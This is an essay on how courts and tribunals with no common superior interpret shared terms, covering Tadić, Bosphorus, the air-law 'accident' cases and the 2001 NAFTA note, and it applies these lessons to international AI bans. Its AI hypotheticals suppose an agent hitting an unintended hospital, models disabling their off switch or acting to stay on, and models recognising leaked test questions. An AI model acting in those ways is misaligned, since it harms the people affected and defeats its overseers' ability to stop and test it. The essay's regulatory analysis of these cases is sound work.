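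The Security Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal in 1993. The UN Charter makes the International Court of Justice the UN's principal judicial organ, but that status does not give it power over other tribunals. In 2001 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges said there was no hierarchy between the two, and applied overall control again. Tadić could not appeal to the International Court, because only states can be parties there, and Bosnia could not appeal to the tribunal. Unlike national judges in the EU, who can refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice, the tribunal's judges had no way to refer one to the International Court. The Security Council could have asked the International Court for an advisory opinion, but it never did, and the opinion would not have bound the tribunal.

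States could have chosen a test in a treaty, but they have never turned the Commission's articles on state responsibility into one. Even Article 8 uses the word "control" without specifying how much is required, and the commentary leaves that to be judged case by case. The tribunal closed at the end of 2017, so the two courts can no longer coordinate on the question.

### "Control" over an AI system

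An AI ban could produce a similar dispute if several bodies have to decide who controlled a system. Suppose a ministry hires a company to run an AI agent that probes foreign computer networks, and the agent shuts down a hospital that was not on its target list. A criminal court would ask whether an engineer at the company intended or foresaw the shutdown. An international court would ask whether the state was responsible, which might depend on whether the ministry directed that operation or only the campaign as a whole. Before letting the company sell the agent to anyone else, a market regulator would ask whether operators can reliably stop it.

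The three bodies could find the engineer innocent, the state responsible and the product unfit for sale without any of them misreading the law. But the word "control" might appear in all three decisions. If the regulator wrote that the company "lacked control" of the agent, the state's lawyers could quote this to the international court as evidence that nobody had directed the attack, even though the regulator had only examined whether the company could switch the agent off.

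Bodies can also disagree about the same question. One way to check is to ask whether each body would keep its test if it had to answer the other's question. The Yugoslavia tribunal said it would, so its disagreement with the Court was real. Drafters of an AI ban could prevent some of the confusion by describing the power they mean, such as the ability to halt a system within a minute, instead of writing "control".

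## The Bosphorus case: one European court trusting another

Two courts with no common superior can avoid a conflict if one trusts the other under certain conditions. Since 2005 the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has trusted the EU's Court of Justice in this way. The Strasbourg court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, including all 27 EU members. The EU has not joined the Convention, so nobody can sue it in Strasbourg. But people can sue a member state there for doing what EU law required, and the two courts might then give that state opposite instructions.

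### The aircraft in Dublin

In April 1992 Bosphorus, a new Turkish charter airline, leased two Boeing 737s for four years from Yugoslavia's national airline. It paid $1 million up front for each plus $150,000 a month, and it had no other planes. A year later the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions over the Yugoslav wars and told states to impound any aircraft in which a Yugoslav person or company held a "majority or controlling interest". A European regulation made this law in every member state. In May 1993 one of the planes flew to Dublin for maintenance. Bosphorus paid the $250,000 bill, but Irish officials stopped the plane while it was waiting to take off.

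The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bosphorus Hava Yolları Turizm ve Ticaret Anonim Şirketi v. Ireland* (2005) describes how officials and judges read the word "interest" differently. Turkey's foreign ministry thought the leased planes did not break the sanctions. The UN sanctions committee thought Yugoslav ownership was enough to ground them, and Ireland's transport minister followed the committee. In June 1994 an Irish High Court judge disagreed with both, because the Yugoslav airline had no say in how Bosphorus ran its business. The minister appealed, and Ireland's Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which ruled in July 1996 that the regulation covered the plane. By then Bosphorus had lost about three years of its four-year lease. The Yugoslav airline had been allowed to fly its own planes again since late 1994, because the UN had suspended the sanctions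 except for aircraft already impounded.

Bosphorus complained to Strasbourg that Ireland had violated its right to property. The Strasbourg judges left the meaning of "interest" to the EU's courts, which they considered better placed to interpret EU law. They asked only whether the result was compatible with the Convention.

### How the presumption works

The judges wanted to avoid two outcomes. If a state could escape the Convention by handing powers to an international organisation, it could switch off people's rights whenever it liked. But if Strasbourg fully reviewed everything EU law required, it would in effect supervise an organisation that had never joined, and states would hesitate to cooperate. The compromise was the presumption of equivalent protection, which works in four steps:

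1. The court asks whether the state had a choice. The presumption covers only what EU law strictly required, and the state remains fully responsible for anything it chose to do.
2. It asks whether the organisation protects human rights at least as well as the Convention, both in the rights it recognises and in the procedures for enforcing them. The protection has to be "comparable", not identical.
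3. If so, the court presumes that the state respected the Convention.
4. The person complaining can rebut the presumption by showing that protection in their own case was "manifestly deficient".

Ireland had no choice, because the regulation was binding and the Irish Supreme Court had to follow the Court of Justice. The European Court of Human Rights also found the EU's protection of rights comparable to its own. Private parties could rarely sue directly in the Court of Justice, but they could rely on EU law in national courts, which could refer questions to it. The human rights court found no failure in this system of review, so it ruled unanimously against the company.

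The judgment doesn't define "manifestly deficient". In a separate opinion, Judge Georg Ress suggested that protection would fall short if the Court of Justice had no power to hear the complaint, restricted access too much, or departed from well-established Strasbourg case law. He thought it would be difficult to call a ruling manifestly deficient if it answered a question the Strasbourg court had never decided, so on his approach applicants would have the least protection on new legal questions.

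### The German *Solange* decisions

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already developed a similar idea. A German trading firm had lost a deposit under European farm rules because it exported less maize meal than its licence required. The Court of Justice upheld the rules. In 1974 the German court also found nothing wrong with the deposit, but it held that it would go on checking European law against Germany's constitution as long as the European Community, the EU's predecessor, lacked an adequate catalogue of fundamental rights. Lawyers call the decision *Solange I*, after the German for "as long as".

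The Court of Justice then developed its own case law on fundamental rights, and in 1986 the German court reversed its earlier condition. Under *Solange II*, it would stop checking European law as long as the Community generally protected rights about as well as Germany did. Neither court had to accept the other as its superior. Peters notes that international courts now use many techniques first invented to fit EU law and national law together.

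In 1990 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the Strasbourg court, adopted a similar condition in *M. & Co.* and rejected a German company's complaint without examining the merits. *Bosphorus* goes further by letting the court examine each case. It is also easier to rebut than the German version. Since a decision on banana imports in 2000, a claimant in Germany has had to show that EU protection has declined in general, while in Strasbourg a failure in one case is enough. The *Solange* promise also covers only fundamental rights, so in 2020 the German court could still reject the Court of Justice's ruling on bond purchases.

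### Three later tests

In *Michaud v. France* (2012), a Paris lawyer objected to a rule that made lawyers report clients they suspected of money laundering. France had adopted the rule to carry out EU directives, and its government argued that *Bosphorus* had given the EU system a "certificate of conventionality". The European Court of Human Rights refused to apply the presumption, partly because a directive leaves states some choice in how to reach its aim. France's highest administrative court had also declined to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which had never examined whether the reporting duty respected the right to private life. The EU's review might be comparable in general, but nobody had applied it to this question. The Strasbourg court therefore examined the rule itself and upheld it, partly because French lawyers report to the head of their bar, who can decide not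 to pass a report on.

Strasbourg Observers (2012), a blog on the court's work, called this approach "highly casuistic", meaning that it depends heavily on the facts of each case. This makes it hard for governments to predict when the presumption will protect them.

*Avotiņš* (2016) was about a Latvian who owed money to a Cypriot company. A court in Cyprus ordered him, in his absence, to pay, and Latvia enforced the order. Strasbourg Observers had described the Strasbourg court as still working out its approach, and Johansen (2016) notes that this case was the first in which it extended the presumption to mutual recognition, under which EU states accept each other's decisions. Latvia's Supreme Court had not checked whether Avotiņš could still appeal in Cyprus. It turned out that he could have, and he lost his case in Strasbourg. The *Joint Concurring Opinion of Judges Lemmens and Briede*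 (2016) describes the majority as having found a shortcoming but no manifest deficiency. The two judges disagreed with some of the reasoning but also found no violation, so even here it is uncertain whether the lenient standard changed the result.

The presumption finally failed to protect a state in *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* (2021), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. France had surrendered two men to Romania in 2016 under European arrest warrants, which EU states must normally carry out for each other.

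Codrut Moldovan faced seven and a half years in prison for human trafficking. He showed the French judges several Strasbourg rulings on overcrowding in Romanian prisons. Romania replied that he would probably go to Gherla Prison and have 2–3 square metres of space, including his bed. The French court added "at least" before this figure and approved the surrender, although Strasbourg's minimum is 3 square metres. The Strasbourg judges found a manifest deficiency and a violation of the ban on inhuman treatment. France had to pay Moldovan €5,000, according to the legal journal eucrim. Julié and Fauvarque (2021) note in *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* that this was the first time Strasbourg had found that carrying out a European arrest warrant violated the ban.

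Sweden had given Gregorian Bivolaru, the leader of a yoga movement, refugee status before Romania joined the EU, accepting that he risked persecution in Romania. France's Court of Cassation refused to ask the Court of Justice whether this status prevented his surrender. Because the question was serious and new, the refusal meant that the presumption, which Moldovan had overcome, did not apply. The Strasbourg judges examined the risk of persecution themselves, found too little evidence of it, and ruled against Bivolaru on this point.

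The Moldovan ruling did not contradict the Court of Justice, which had told national judges in April 2016 to check the risk to each prisoner. The French court had applied that test badly. None of these cases shows what would happen if Strasbourg thought the Court of Justice itself had misread a human right.

### If the EU joins the Convention

According to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, the EU has been legally required to join the European Convention on Human Rights since December 2009. Negotiators agreed on a draft in 2013, but the Court of Justice rejected it in an opinion the next year. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, counts 11 problems that the Court wanted fixed. One was that joining could make EU states check each other's human rights record where EU law requires them to trust each other. Johansen quotes the Strasbourg court calling the opinion "a great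 disappointment".

Negotiators agreed on a revised draft in March 2023, but the EU had still not joined the Convention in December 2025 (ECHR Blog, 2025). *Between lights and shadows* reports that the European Commission asked the Court of Justice for an opinion on the new draft on 21 November. Even with a favourable opinion, the agreement would need a unanimous vote of EU governments, the European Parliament's consent and approval in each member state (Council of the EU, 2025). The Convention's other members must also ratify it, as *EU Accession to the ECHR* explains.

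Once the EU joined, people could challenge it directly, and the Strasbourg court would have to decide whether to keep the presumption. The draft would also let the Court of Justice examine an EU rule first if it had not already done so, which would help in cases like *Michaud*.

### Does the presumption favour the EU?

The presumption's main advantage is that neither court has to rank above the other. Ireland could obey the Court of Justice without violating the Convention, and the Strasbourg court kept the power to intervene if something went badly wrong. The two courts that disagreed over the control of armed groups had no such arrangement.

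Six of the seventeen judges in *Bosphorus* accepted the result but warned of double standards. They argued that the Convention sets a minimum, so it is odd to let EU law fall below it as long as the gap is not manifest. A Turkish company that loses its plane under a purely Turkish law gets a full review in Strasbourg, but the review is lighter if an EU regulation requires a member state to take the plane. They also objected that the majority had assessed the EU system in general, when the fairness of taking someone's property has to be judged on the facts of the case.

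The majority answered that keeping international commitments is itself an important public interest, and that demanding identical protection would make cooperation harder. The presumption could also be rebutted, and the finding that EU protection was comparable could never be final. Later rulings suggest that other organisations don't get the same treatment automatically. In 2013 a chamber of the court held that the UN's sanctions system did not offer equivalent protection, and in 2019 the court declined in principle to extend the presumption to the market rules that Norway shares with the EU.

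This justifies some trust in the EU, but it is a less convincing reason to tolerate every violation that isn't manifest. In practice the court seems stricter where a right has no exceptions. The ban on inhuman treatment is absolute, so it is the closest thing to a red line in these cases. The presumption applied to Moldovan's claim but not to Bivolaru's refugee claim, yet the judges asked nearly the same question both times, which was whether the French court had strong enough evidence of a real risk that it should have refused.

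### A rule for AI regulators

A regulator could adopt a similar rule for AI bans by accepting another body's finding that a system is lawful if that body's procedure is comparable, unless the finding is manifestly deficient. A comparable procedure would need tests that can catch a violation, enough access to the model, independence from the developer, and a way for outsiders to reopen the case.

Suppose Canada and Japan both ban models that resist shutdown, and interpret the ban the same way. Japan's safety institute runs 2,000 trials in which it orders a model to shut down. The model never resists, so Japan's regulator clears it. Canada would have run 3,000 trials with other prompts, but it has reviewed Japan's procedure and found it comparable, so it accepts the clearance without testing the model again.

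Suppose the company sells Canadians a version that can operate a computer, but Japan tested only a chatbot. As in *Michaud*, nobody has applied the trusted procedure to the question being decided, so Canada should test this version itself. Canada may still find it lawful.

Or suppose researchers had sent Japan's regulator records of the model disabling its off switch in 40 of 1,000 ordinary runs, and the regulator cleared the model because the company promised it had fixed the problem. The regulator's review would be manifestly deficient, much like the French court's reliance on Romania's assurances.

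The case would be harder if the model interfered twice in Japan's 2,000 trials and Japan attributed both to software faults, but Canada's experts read the same records and thought the model probably acted to stay on. The evidence supports either view, so the rule requires Canada to let the model in. That may be reasonable for cooperation on ordinary product standards, but it is hard to accept for a ban without exceptions. For red lines, a serious and well-documented complaint should probably be enough for Canada to examine the evidence afresh, as the Strasbourg judges did for Moldovan.

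The greatest danger is that one body keeps trusting another after the other's testing has got worse. In Bivolaru's case the French government argued that Romania had been entitled to other members' trust since joining the EU in 2007, but the Strasbourg court had been finding violations at Gherla Prison since 2010. A safety institute's testing could get worse faster, for example if its best testers left or if its test questions leaked into training data and models learned to recognise them.

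Canada's finding that Japan's procedure is comparable should therefore expire after, say, a year, and Canada should retest some of the models Japan clears. A few random checks would not be enough. If Japan cleared 20 models a year and five of those clearances were wrong, two random retests would miss all five about 55% of the time, even if Canada's own tests were perfect. After two years, there would be a 30% chance that Canada had caught none of the wrong clearances. Canada would do better to retest the models that outside researchers have complained about, and to require Japan to report any change in its tests or staff.

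## The word "accident" in air law: national courts with no court above them

National courts that apply the same treaty can keep its meaning roughly uniform by reading each other's judgments, even if no court ranks above them and none has promised to trust another. This practice is a form of mutual reference, in which a body considers how others have read a rule before deciding what it means. Courts have relied on it for decades to interpret the word "accident" in air law.

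Under the Warsaw Convention of 1929, an airline must pay if an "accident" on board an international flight, or during boarding or leaving, causes a passenger's death or bodily injury. The Montreal Convention of 1999, which has replaced the older treaty on most routes, keeps the word, and neither treaty defines it. Under Montreal, an airline must pay up to roughly $200,000 in proven damages even if it did nothing wrong. But if there was no accident, the passenger usually gets nothing, because the highest courts in Britain and the United States have held that the treaty rules out other claims.

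### Air France v. Saks

In November 1980 Valerie Saks felt severe pain in her left ear as her flight from Paris descended to Los Angeles. A doctor later concluded that she had become permanently deaf in that ear. The cabin pressure system had worked normally, but a federal appeals court found that there had been an accident. It borrowed a definition from another aviation treaty, under which an accident is any "occurrence associated with the operation of an aircraft".

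The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Air France v. Saks* (1985). The justices rejected the borrowed definition because it was written for crash investigations and had nothing to do with who pays. They reasoned that "accident" in Warsaw's rule on passengers presumably means something different from "occurrence" in its rule on baggage. Because continental lawyers had drafted the treaty in French, the justices also checked what *accident* meant in French law. They gave "considerable weight" to the opinions of courts in other countries that had joined the treaty. They found few decisions on the point, but a Paris court had held in 1979 that the word covers fortuitous or unpredictable causes.

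The Court defined an accident as an "unexpected or unusual event or happening that is external to the passenger". Saks lost because her ear had reacted to a normal flight. The definition is still fairly generous, since a passenger only has to show that one link in the chain of causes was such an event. The justices cited earlier rulings that had applied the treaty to terrorist attacks and to a drunken passenger who fell on someone.

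Courts elsewhere adopted the definition. In *Barclay v British Airways Plc* (2008), England's Court of Appeal called *Saks* the leading case "by common consent", under the Montreal Convention as well as the Warsaw Convention.

### Blood clots and cigarette smoke

Passengers in several countries later sued over deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can form when people sit still for hours. On 20 December 2002, an English and an Australian court gave seemingly contradictory rulings, as Mondaq's *DVT* (2003) reported. The English judge held that a passenger's unusual reaction to a normal flight was not an accident. The Australian judge refused to throw out a claim by Brian Povey, who had flown from Sydney to London and back within a week and said a clot had caused a stroke. Povey complained that the seats were cramped, that the crew discouraged him from moving around and served him alcohol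 and coffee, and that nobody warned him of the risk.

Appeal courts in England and Australia ruled for the airlines in 2003. England's Court of Appeal reasoned that inaction is a "non-event", so a failure to warn cannot be an accident. Six months later, Victoria's Court of Appeal agreed, after considering American and other foreign rulings at length.

Two months after that, the U.S. Supreme Court took the opposite view of inaction in *Olympic Airways v. Husain* (2004). Abid Hanson, who had asthma, sat three rows in front of the smoking section on a flight from Athens. His wife asked a flight attendant three times to move him. The attendant refused, saying the plane was full, although it had 11 empty seats. Hanson died during the flight. Six justices held that the refusal was an accident. They rejected the airline's argument that a failure to act can never be one, and gave the example of a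 crew that does not divert to a nearby airport while a passenger is dying.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Sandra Day O'Connor, who had written *Saks*. He accused the majority of failing to seriously consider how other countries' courts had answered the question. He gave three reasons to consider those rulings. They are evidence of what the parties originally understood the treaty to mean. The parties presumably wanted their courts to interpret the treaty consistently, since its preamble mentions regulating liability "in a uniform manner". Even when judges disagree with foreign appeal courts, they owe those courts' conclusions respectful consideration.

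The majority answered in a footnote that the English judges had discussed Hanson's case and agreed that his death resulted from an accident, because they saw the refusal as part of a larger event, his exposure to smoke. It added that the highest courts of England and Australia had not yet ruled, and it rejected the lower courts' reasoning where it differed from the majority's own.

Scalia had the better argument. The English court allowed the claim because it thought something had happened, while the American majority held that it didn't matter whether anything had. If a crew did nothing for a passenger who collapsed, those two rules could give different results. Scalia also pointed out that the majority could have avoided the conflict by treating the refusal as an action, as the English court had, and leaving the question of inaction open. (He would not have done so himself, because he read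 the facts differently.)

The highest courts then made the outcomes consistent without settling this point. In June 2005 the High Court of Australia rejected Povey's claim in *Povey v Qantas Airways Limited* (2005). In the main judgment, the judges said that countries should interpret treaties uniformly, but that the ultimate question is still what the treaty provides. They accepted that an omission can bring about an accident, but found that nothing unusual had happened on board. The ODG archive (2005) reports that the court ruled six to one and that Canadian courts had taken a similar view. Justice Michael McHugh thought that the crew's conduct, such as encouraging Povey to stay in his seat, could amount to an accident.

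The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also ruled for the airlines that December. In *Deep Vein Thrombosis and Air Travel Group Litigation* it treated the *Saks* definition as a useful paraphrase and the words of the treaty as "the ultimate test". Two American appeals courts had already rejected similar claims in 2004. Courts in four countries took three years to reach the same result on blood clots.

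### Hot coffee, and how far the readings agree

The EU is itself a party to the Montreal Convention, so its Court of Justice can decide what "accident" means for the 27 member states. It first did so in December 2019. A six-year-old girl was flying from Mallorca to Vienna when her father's hot coffee tipped over and scalded her, and nobody could establish why it tipped. The airline argued that only hazards typical of aviation count. The Court rejected that argument and defined an accident as an unforeseen, harmful and involuntary event. It held that this covers injuries from any object used to serve passengers on board.

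An American court would probably have decided the case the same way, since a cup tipping over is an unexpected event external to the passenger. The EU judges did not cite *Saks*, although their advocate general had discussed it.

Courts now broadly agree that a passenger's bad reaction to a normal flight is not an accident. They still differ in less typical cases:

- **Unexplained falls.** In *Barclay*, a passenger hurt her knee when her foot slipped on a plastic strip in the cabin floor. The strip was a normal part of the aircraft, so the English judges found no accident. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that a woman who fell on the aircraft stairs in Vienna for no ascertainable reason had suffered one.
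- **Deliberate harm.** American courts treat a hijacking as an accident because the passengers didn't expect it. The EU definition requires an "involuntary" event, which would exclude a hijacking if a court took the word literally.
- **Inaction.** A crew's refusal to help can be an accident in the United States. In Australia a court would first have to identify something unusual that happened on board.

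The agreement makes the law predictable, but it is weaker evidence that the *Saks* definition is right than the number of courts suggests, because a court can adopt the definition without examining it. In *Povey*, both sides accepted the definition, so the Australian judges had no need to test it.

### A treaty that requires uniform reading

The United Nations sales convention of 1980, known as the CISG, governs many sales between businesses in different countries. Almost 100 states have joined it, and it too has no court of its own. Article 7(1) requires anyone interpreting the convention to consider its international character and "the need to promote uniformity in its application". In effect, this gives courts a duty to consider each other's decisions, though nobody enforces it.

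Judges can follow foreign rulings only if they can find them. National correspondents therefore send decisions to a United Nations database, CLOUT (Case Law on UNCITRAL Texts, after the UN's trade law commission), which publishes summaries in the UN's six official languages. A judge in Peru can learn there what a German court decided without reading German, but the database does not settle which of two conflicting rulings is right. Journals also publish summaries. *Povey v. Qantas Airways Limited (2005)* (Zeller, 2005) summarised the Australian ruling for the *Uniform Law Review* in the year it came out.

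A well-known pair of cases shows how this can work. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a Swiss seller's delivery of New Zealand mussels, which contained more cadmium than German health authorities recommended. It held that a seller need not normally know the safety standards of the buyer's country. Exceptions include cases where the same standards apply in the seller's country or special circumstances mean the seller should know them.

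Four years later, an Italian company relied on that ruling after mammography machines it had sold to a firm in Louisiana failed American safety rules. Arbitrators decided that the case fell within the exception for special circumstances, and a federal court in Louisiana upheld their award after examining the German reasoning. The American buyer therefore won under a German rule that favors sellers. However, the court was only reviewing an arbitration, which demands less of a judge than deciding the question from scratch.

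Such borrowing seems to be uncommon. Legal scholars of the convention mostly report that judges seldom cite foreign rulings, and an Italian judgment from Vigevano became famous in 2000 largely because it cited about forty. Firm numbers are scarce, and citation counts would be misleading anyway, because a judge may follow a foreign ruling without citing it, or cite one only to dismiss it, as the majority did in *Husain*.

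More commonly, judges read the treaty through their home law, a habit scholars call the "homeward trend". In 2004 a federal judge in Illinois had to decide whether a frozen Russian port excused a seller's failure to deliver used railway rails. The CISG has its own article on such obstacles, but the judge took guidance from American rulings on a similar provision of domestic sales law. This is understandable, since the judge knew those rulings and the lawyers on both sides had relied on them. But if a German judge did the same with German law, the two countries would have different rules under the same article.

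### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which is not yet in force, would also depend largely on national courts and regulators. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* dates the EU's ratification to 15 May 2026. In September, the EU was still the only signatory to have ratified the convention, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

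The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. If the fifth came on 10 March 2027, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 July. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, and its members appear to have left it to the EU to join. The three will therefore probably have to come from non-EU countries such as Britain and Norway.

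Once the convention is in force, government representatives will meet as a Conference of the Parties. Article 23 lets the Conference make specific recommendations on interpretation and help settle disputes amicably. These recommendations are not binding by themselves, but one that every party accepted as its agreed reading would carry weight under the Vienna Convention's rules. Portfolio suggests that some governments may be slow to ratify partly because the Conference could develop common expectations about what the convention requires.

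For now the convention contains little that could become a red line. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether a moratorium or ban is needed for certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Norway could ban software that reads employees' emotions while Japan allowed it, and both would have complied. The convention also lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

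Suppose the parties later added a ban on systems that resist shutdown. A model ignores 12 of 1,000 stop commands because of a software fault, and a Norwegian court finds that it did not "resist" them. The Conference's secretariat publishes a summary with the wording of the commands, the number of failures, the evidence of a fault and the court's reasons. A year later a Japanese regulator tests another model, which ignores 15 of 1,000 commands.

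If the regulator had a duty to explain any departure from earlier readings, it would have to give reasons for declaring the model illegal. It might show that this model had disabled its off switch, in which case the facts differ and the two bodies agree on the law. Or it might argue that the Norwegian court was wrong because operators need to be able to stop a system whatever causes the failure. Developers would then know exactly what the two bodies disagreed about, and the Conference would have a precise question to discuss.

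The duty would not force anyone to agree, and the footnote in *Husain* would probably have satisfied it. A stronger version could require a body to check first whether it can decide the case on narrower grounds that fit the earlier reading, as Scalia thought the majority should have done.

An AI database would also need details that CLOUT doesn't need. Most of its entries would probably come from safety institutes and regulators, which often keep their test results confidential. Publishing the exact prompts would help other testers repeat a test, but the prompts could then end up in training data. A sensible compromise would be to publish each reading and its reasons but share the prompts only among the testing bodies.

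## The 2001 NAFTA note: treaty parties overruling tribunals

Governments that dislike how tribunals read their treaty can issue a joint interpretation, a statement of what they agree the treaty means. Tribunals normally give such a statement weight but aren't bound by it, unless the treaty makes it binding. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force between Canada, Mexico and the United States from 1994 to 2020, made joint interpretations binding on tribunals hearing claims by foreign investors. In July 2001 the three governments used this power to overrule how tribunals had read the phrase "fair and equitable treatment".

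### Three awards the governments disliked

Chapter 11 of NAFTA let a company from one member country bring a claim against another member's government before three arbitrators, who sat only for that case. Tribunals did not have to follow each other's decisions. Neither side could appeal a tribunal's legal rulings, though a court in the country hosting the arbitration could set an award aside on limited grounds.

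Article 1105(1) required each government to treat investments from the other two "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". The word "including" suggests that fairness is part of what international law already requires. Canada thought international law required very little. It relied on *Neer*, a 1926 case about Mexico's investigation of an American's murder. The claims commission in that case held that a government breaches international law's minimum standard only through something like bad faith or a failure obvious to any reasonable person.

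Three tribunals expected more of governments. In *Metalclad* (August 2000), an American company had built a hazardous waste landfill in Mexico after federal officials assured it that it had the necessary permits, but the town then refused it a building permit. The tribunal found that Mexico had breached Article 1105 by not providing a transparent and predictable framework, an idea the tribunal took from elsewhere in NAFTA. A Canadian court struck out that part of the award in May 2001, but the company kept most of its damages on another ground.

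*S.D. Myers* (November 2000) was about an Ohio company that wanted to treat Canadian waste containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Canada closed the border to the waste, and the tribunal found that this discriminated against the company. Two of the three arbitrators thought that, on those facts, the discrimination essentially established a breach of Article 1105 as well.

Pope & Talbot, an American lumber company, exported wood from Canada under a quota system. After the company brought a claim, Canadian officials demanded large numbers of documents, threatened to cut or end its quotas, and misrepresented the company's conduct to their minister. In April 2001 the tribunal found a breach of Article 1105 and interpreted fair treatment as a duty in addition to what international law required.

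The NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal's *Award in Respect of Damages* (2002), a later decision in the same case, admits that the wording of Article 1105 suggests otherwise. The arbitrators relied on the three countries' other investment treaties, many of which gave investors fair treatment as a separate right. NAFTA's Article 1103 required the governments to treat each other's investors at least as well as investors from any other country. An investor who failed to get the broader right under Article 1105 could therefore claim it under Article 1103, and the arbitrators thought the governments could not have intended to make investors take that extra step.

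Politicians also had reasons to act besides the legal ones. According to Foster Garvey's *State Responsibility for Regulatory Measures Under International Law*, critics in all three countries complained that Chapter 11 undermined national sovereignty, and some argued that its drafters never meant tribunals to review regulations.

### What the note said

NAFTA had a Free Trade Commission, made up of the three trade ministers, which could resolve disputes about the agreement's interpretation. Under Article 1131(2), its interpretations were binding on Chapter 11 tribunals. The ministers signed the NAFTA Free Trade Commission's *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions* (2001) on 31 July, 112 days after the Pope & Talbot award. One part opened most case documents to the public. The other part made three points about Article 1105(1):

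1. It requires the minimum standard of treatment that customary international law gives to foreigners.
2. "Fair and equitable treatment" requires nothing beyond that standard.
3. A breach of another NAFTA provision, or of another treaty, does not establish a breach of Article 1105(1).

The second point rejected the reading in *Pope & Talbot*, and the third rejected the reasoning in *S.D. Myers* and much of that in *Metalclad*.

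Suppose an official delays a factory permit for eight months and never explains why. Under the Pope & Talbot reading, a tribunal could ask whether this was fair by the ordinary standards of the three countries. After the note, it had to ask whether customary international law forbids such a delay, and the note did not describe what that law forbids.

### The Pope & Talbot tribunal's reply

The tribunal had found Canada in breach and was still working out the damages when Canada sent it the note without comment. The arbitrators asked who had first proposed the interpretation and whether the ministers knew that Canada would use it in this case. They also raised the principle that no one should be judge in their own cause, since Canada was both the defendant and a member of the body that had just contradicted the finding against it.

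The arbitrators then asked whether the note was an interpretation or an amendment. The ministers could agree on an interpretation themselves, but Article 2202 required an amendment to be approved under each country's own legal procedures. Canada argued that a tribunal had no power to question the label. The arbitrators disagreed, because otherwise the Commission could change anything in the treaty by calling the change an interpretation.

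The NAFTA Arbitral Tribunal noticed that the note referred to "customary international law" and the treaty only to "international law", which also includes treaties. Canada had told the tribunal that it could find no negotiating records. In April 2002 Canada produced about 1,500 pages containing more than forty drafts, and the word "customary" did not qualify "international law" in any draft of what became Article 1105. The tribunal wrote that if it had to decide whether the note was an interpretation or an amendment, it would call it an amendment.

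The drafts are weaker evidence than this suggests. The final wording first appeared in a "Lawyers' Revision" of August 1992, and Canada supplied nothing that explained the change. The governments' reading also fits the word "including" better than the tribunal's. If "international law" covered every treaty, an investor could use Article 1105 to sue over almost any treaty breach, which the negotiators are unlikely to have wanted. The arbitrators' stronger objection was that Canada, the defendant, had helped to rewrite the test in the middle of its own case.

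In the end the arbitrators didn't have to choose. They accepted the note as binding, even on a finding they had already made, and applied it. But they rejected Canada's view that customary international law had not changed since the 1920s, because countries had since signed more than 1,800 bilateral investment treaties, which are evidence of what states now accept. They then found that the officials' conduct failed even Canada's test. Canada therefore lost despite the note, but the company received only $527,000 of the $500 million it had claimed, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*.

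### Later tribunals accept the note

Canadian companies brought the next three important cases against the United States, and all three lost. Mondev, a property developer, complained about how Massachusetts courts had handled its dispute with the city of Boston. ADF made steel for a highway interchange in Virginia and objected to a requirement that the steel be American. Methanex challenged California's ban on a petrol additive made from its methanol.

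In the ADF case, Canada supported the American criticism of the Pope & Talbot award and pointed out that one tribunal's award does not bind another. The ADF tribunal agreed with the governments in January 2003. It reasoned that the parties themselves were the best authority on what they meant, and that nothing in NAFTA let a tribunal decide that their interpretation was really an amendment. The Methanex tribunal went further in 2005, when it thought that even a far-reaching change to a treaty might need only the agreement of all the parties, in whatever form they chose.

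These rulings made the note secure, but they did not give Canada the low standard it had wanted. The Mondev tribunal accepted the note in October 2002 but held that it referred to current custom, which investment treaties had helped to shape. On that view, a government can treat an investor unfairly without doing anything outrageous. Lawyers then began to argue about how much fairness custom required, instead of whether fairness was an addition to custom.

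Two later tribunals applied the same note and gave different answers to that question too. In June 2009 the tribunal in *Glamis Gold*, a case about a Californian mine, held that the *Neer* standard still applied and that an investor who thought custom had become more generous had to prove it. It accepted that people may be shocked today by things that did not shock them in 1926. Less than ten months later, the tribunal in *Merrill & Ring*, a case about Canadian log exports, held that custom now protects investors against conduct that offends a sense of fairness, equity and reasonableness. The investor lost in both cases, but the official who sat on the factory permit would be fairly safe under *Glamis* and at some risk under *Merrill & Ring*.

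The note did end the argument that fair treatment was a free-standing duty. It also stopped tribunals from treating a breach of some other rule as enough to establish a breach of Article 1105. The three governments were satisfied enough to put all three points into the text of the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020. They could probably have prevented much of the later disagreement by listing the kinds of conduct they considered unfair, but they would have had to agree on the list.

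### Where interpretation ends and amendment begins

The International Law Commission has examined what happens when parties agree on a treaty's meaning after concluding it. Its 2018 conclusions, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), are not binding, but they are the most careful general statement on the subject.

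Under the conclusions, a subsequent agreement must include all the parties. A statement signed by only four of five governments may still help an interpreter, but it carries less weight. Even a unanimous agreement need not be legally binding, so an interpreter could still prefer another reading. The commentary by the International Law Commission (2018) gives NAFTA's Article 1131(2) as an example of a provision that expressly makes such agreements binding.

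The conclusions presume that parties who agree on a reading intend to interpret their treaty, not amend it. According to the commentary, courts give parties wide scope to interpret, sometimes even beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. This favours the ADF tribunal's view over that of the *Pope & Talbot* tribunal. But the International Law Commission also accepts that interpretation can be almost impossible to distinguish from amendment, and it found few formal criteria for telling them apart.

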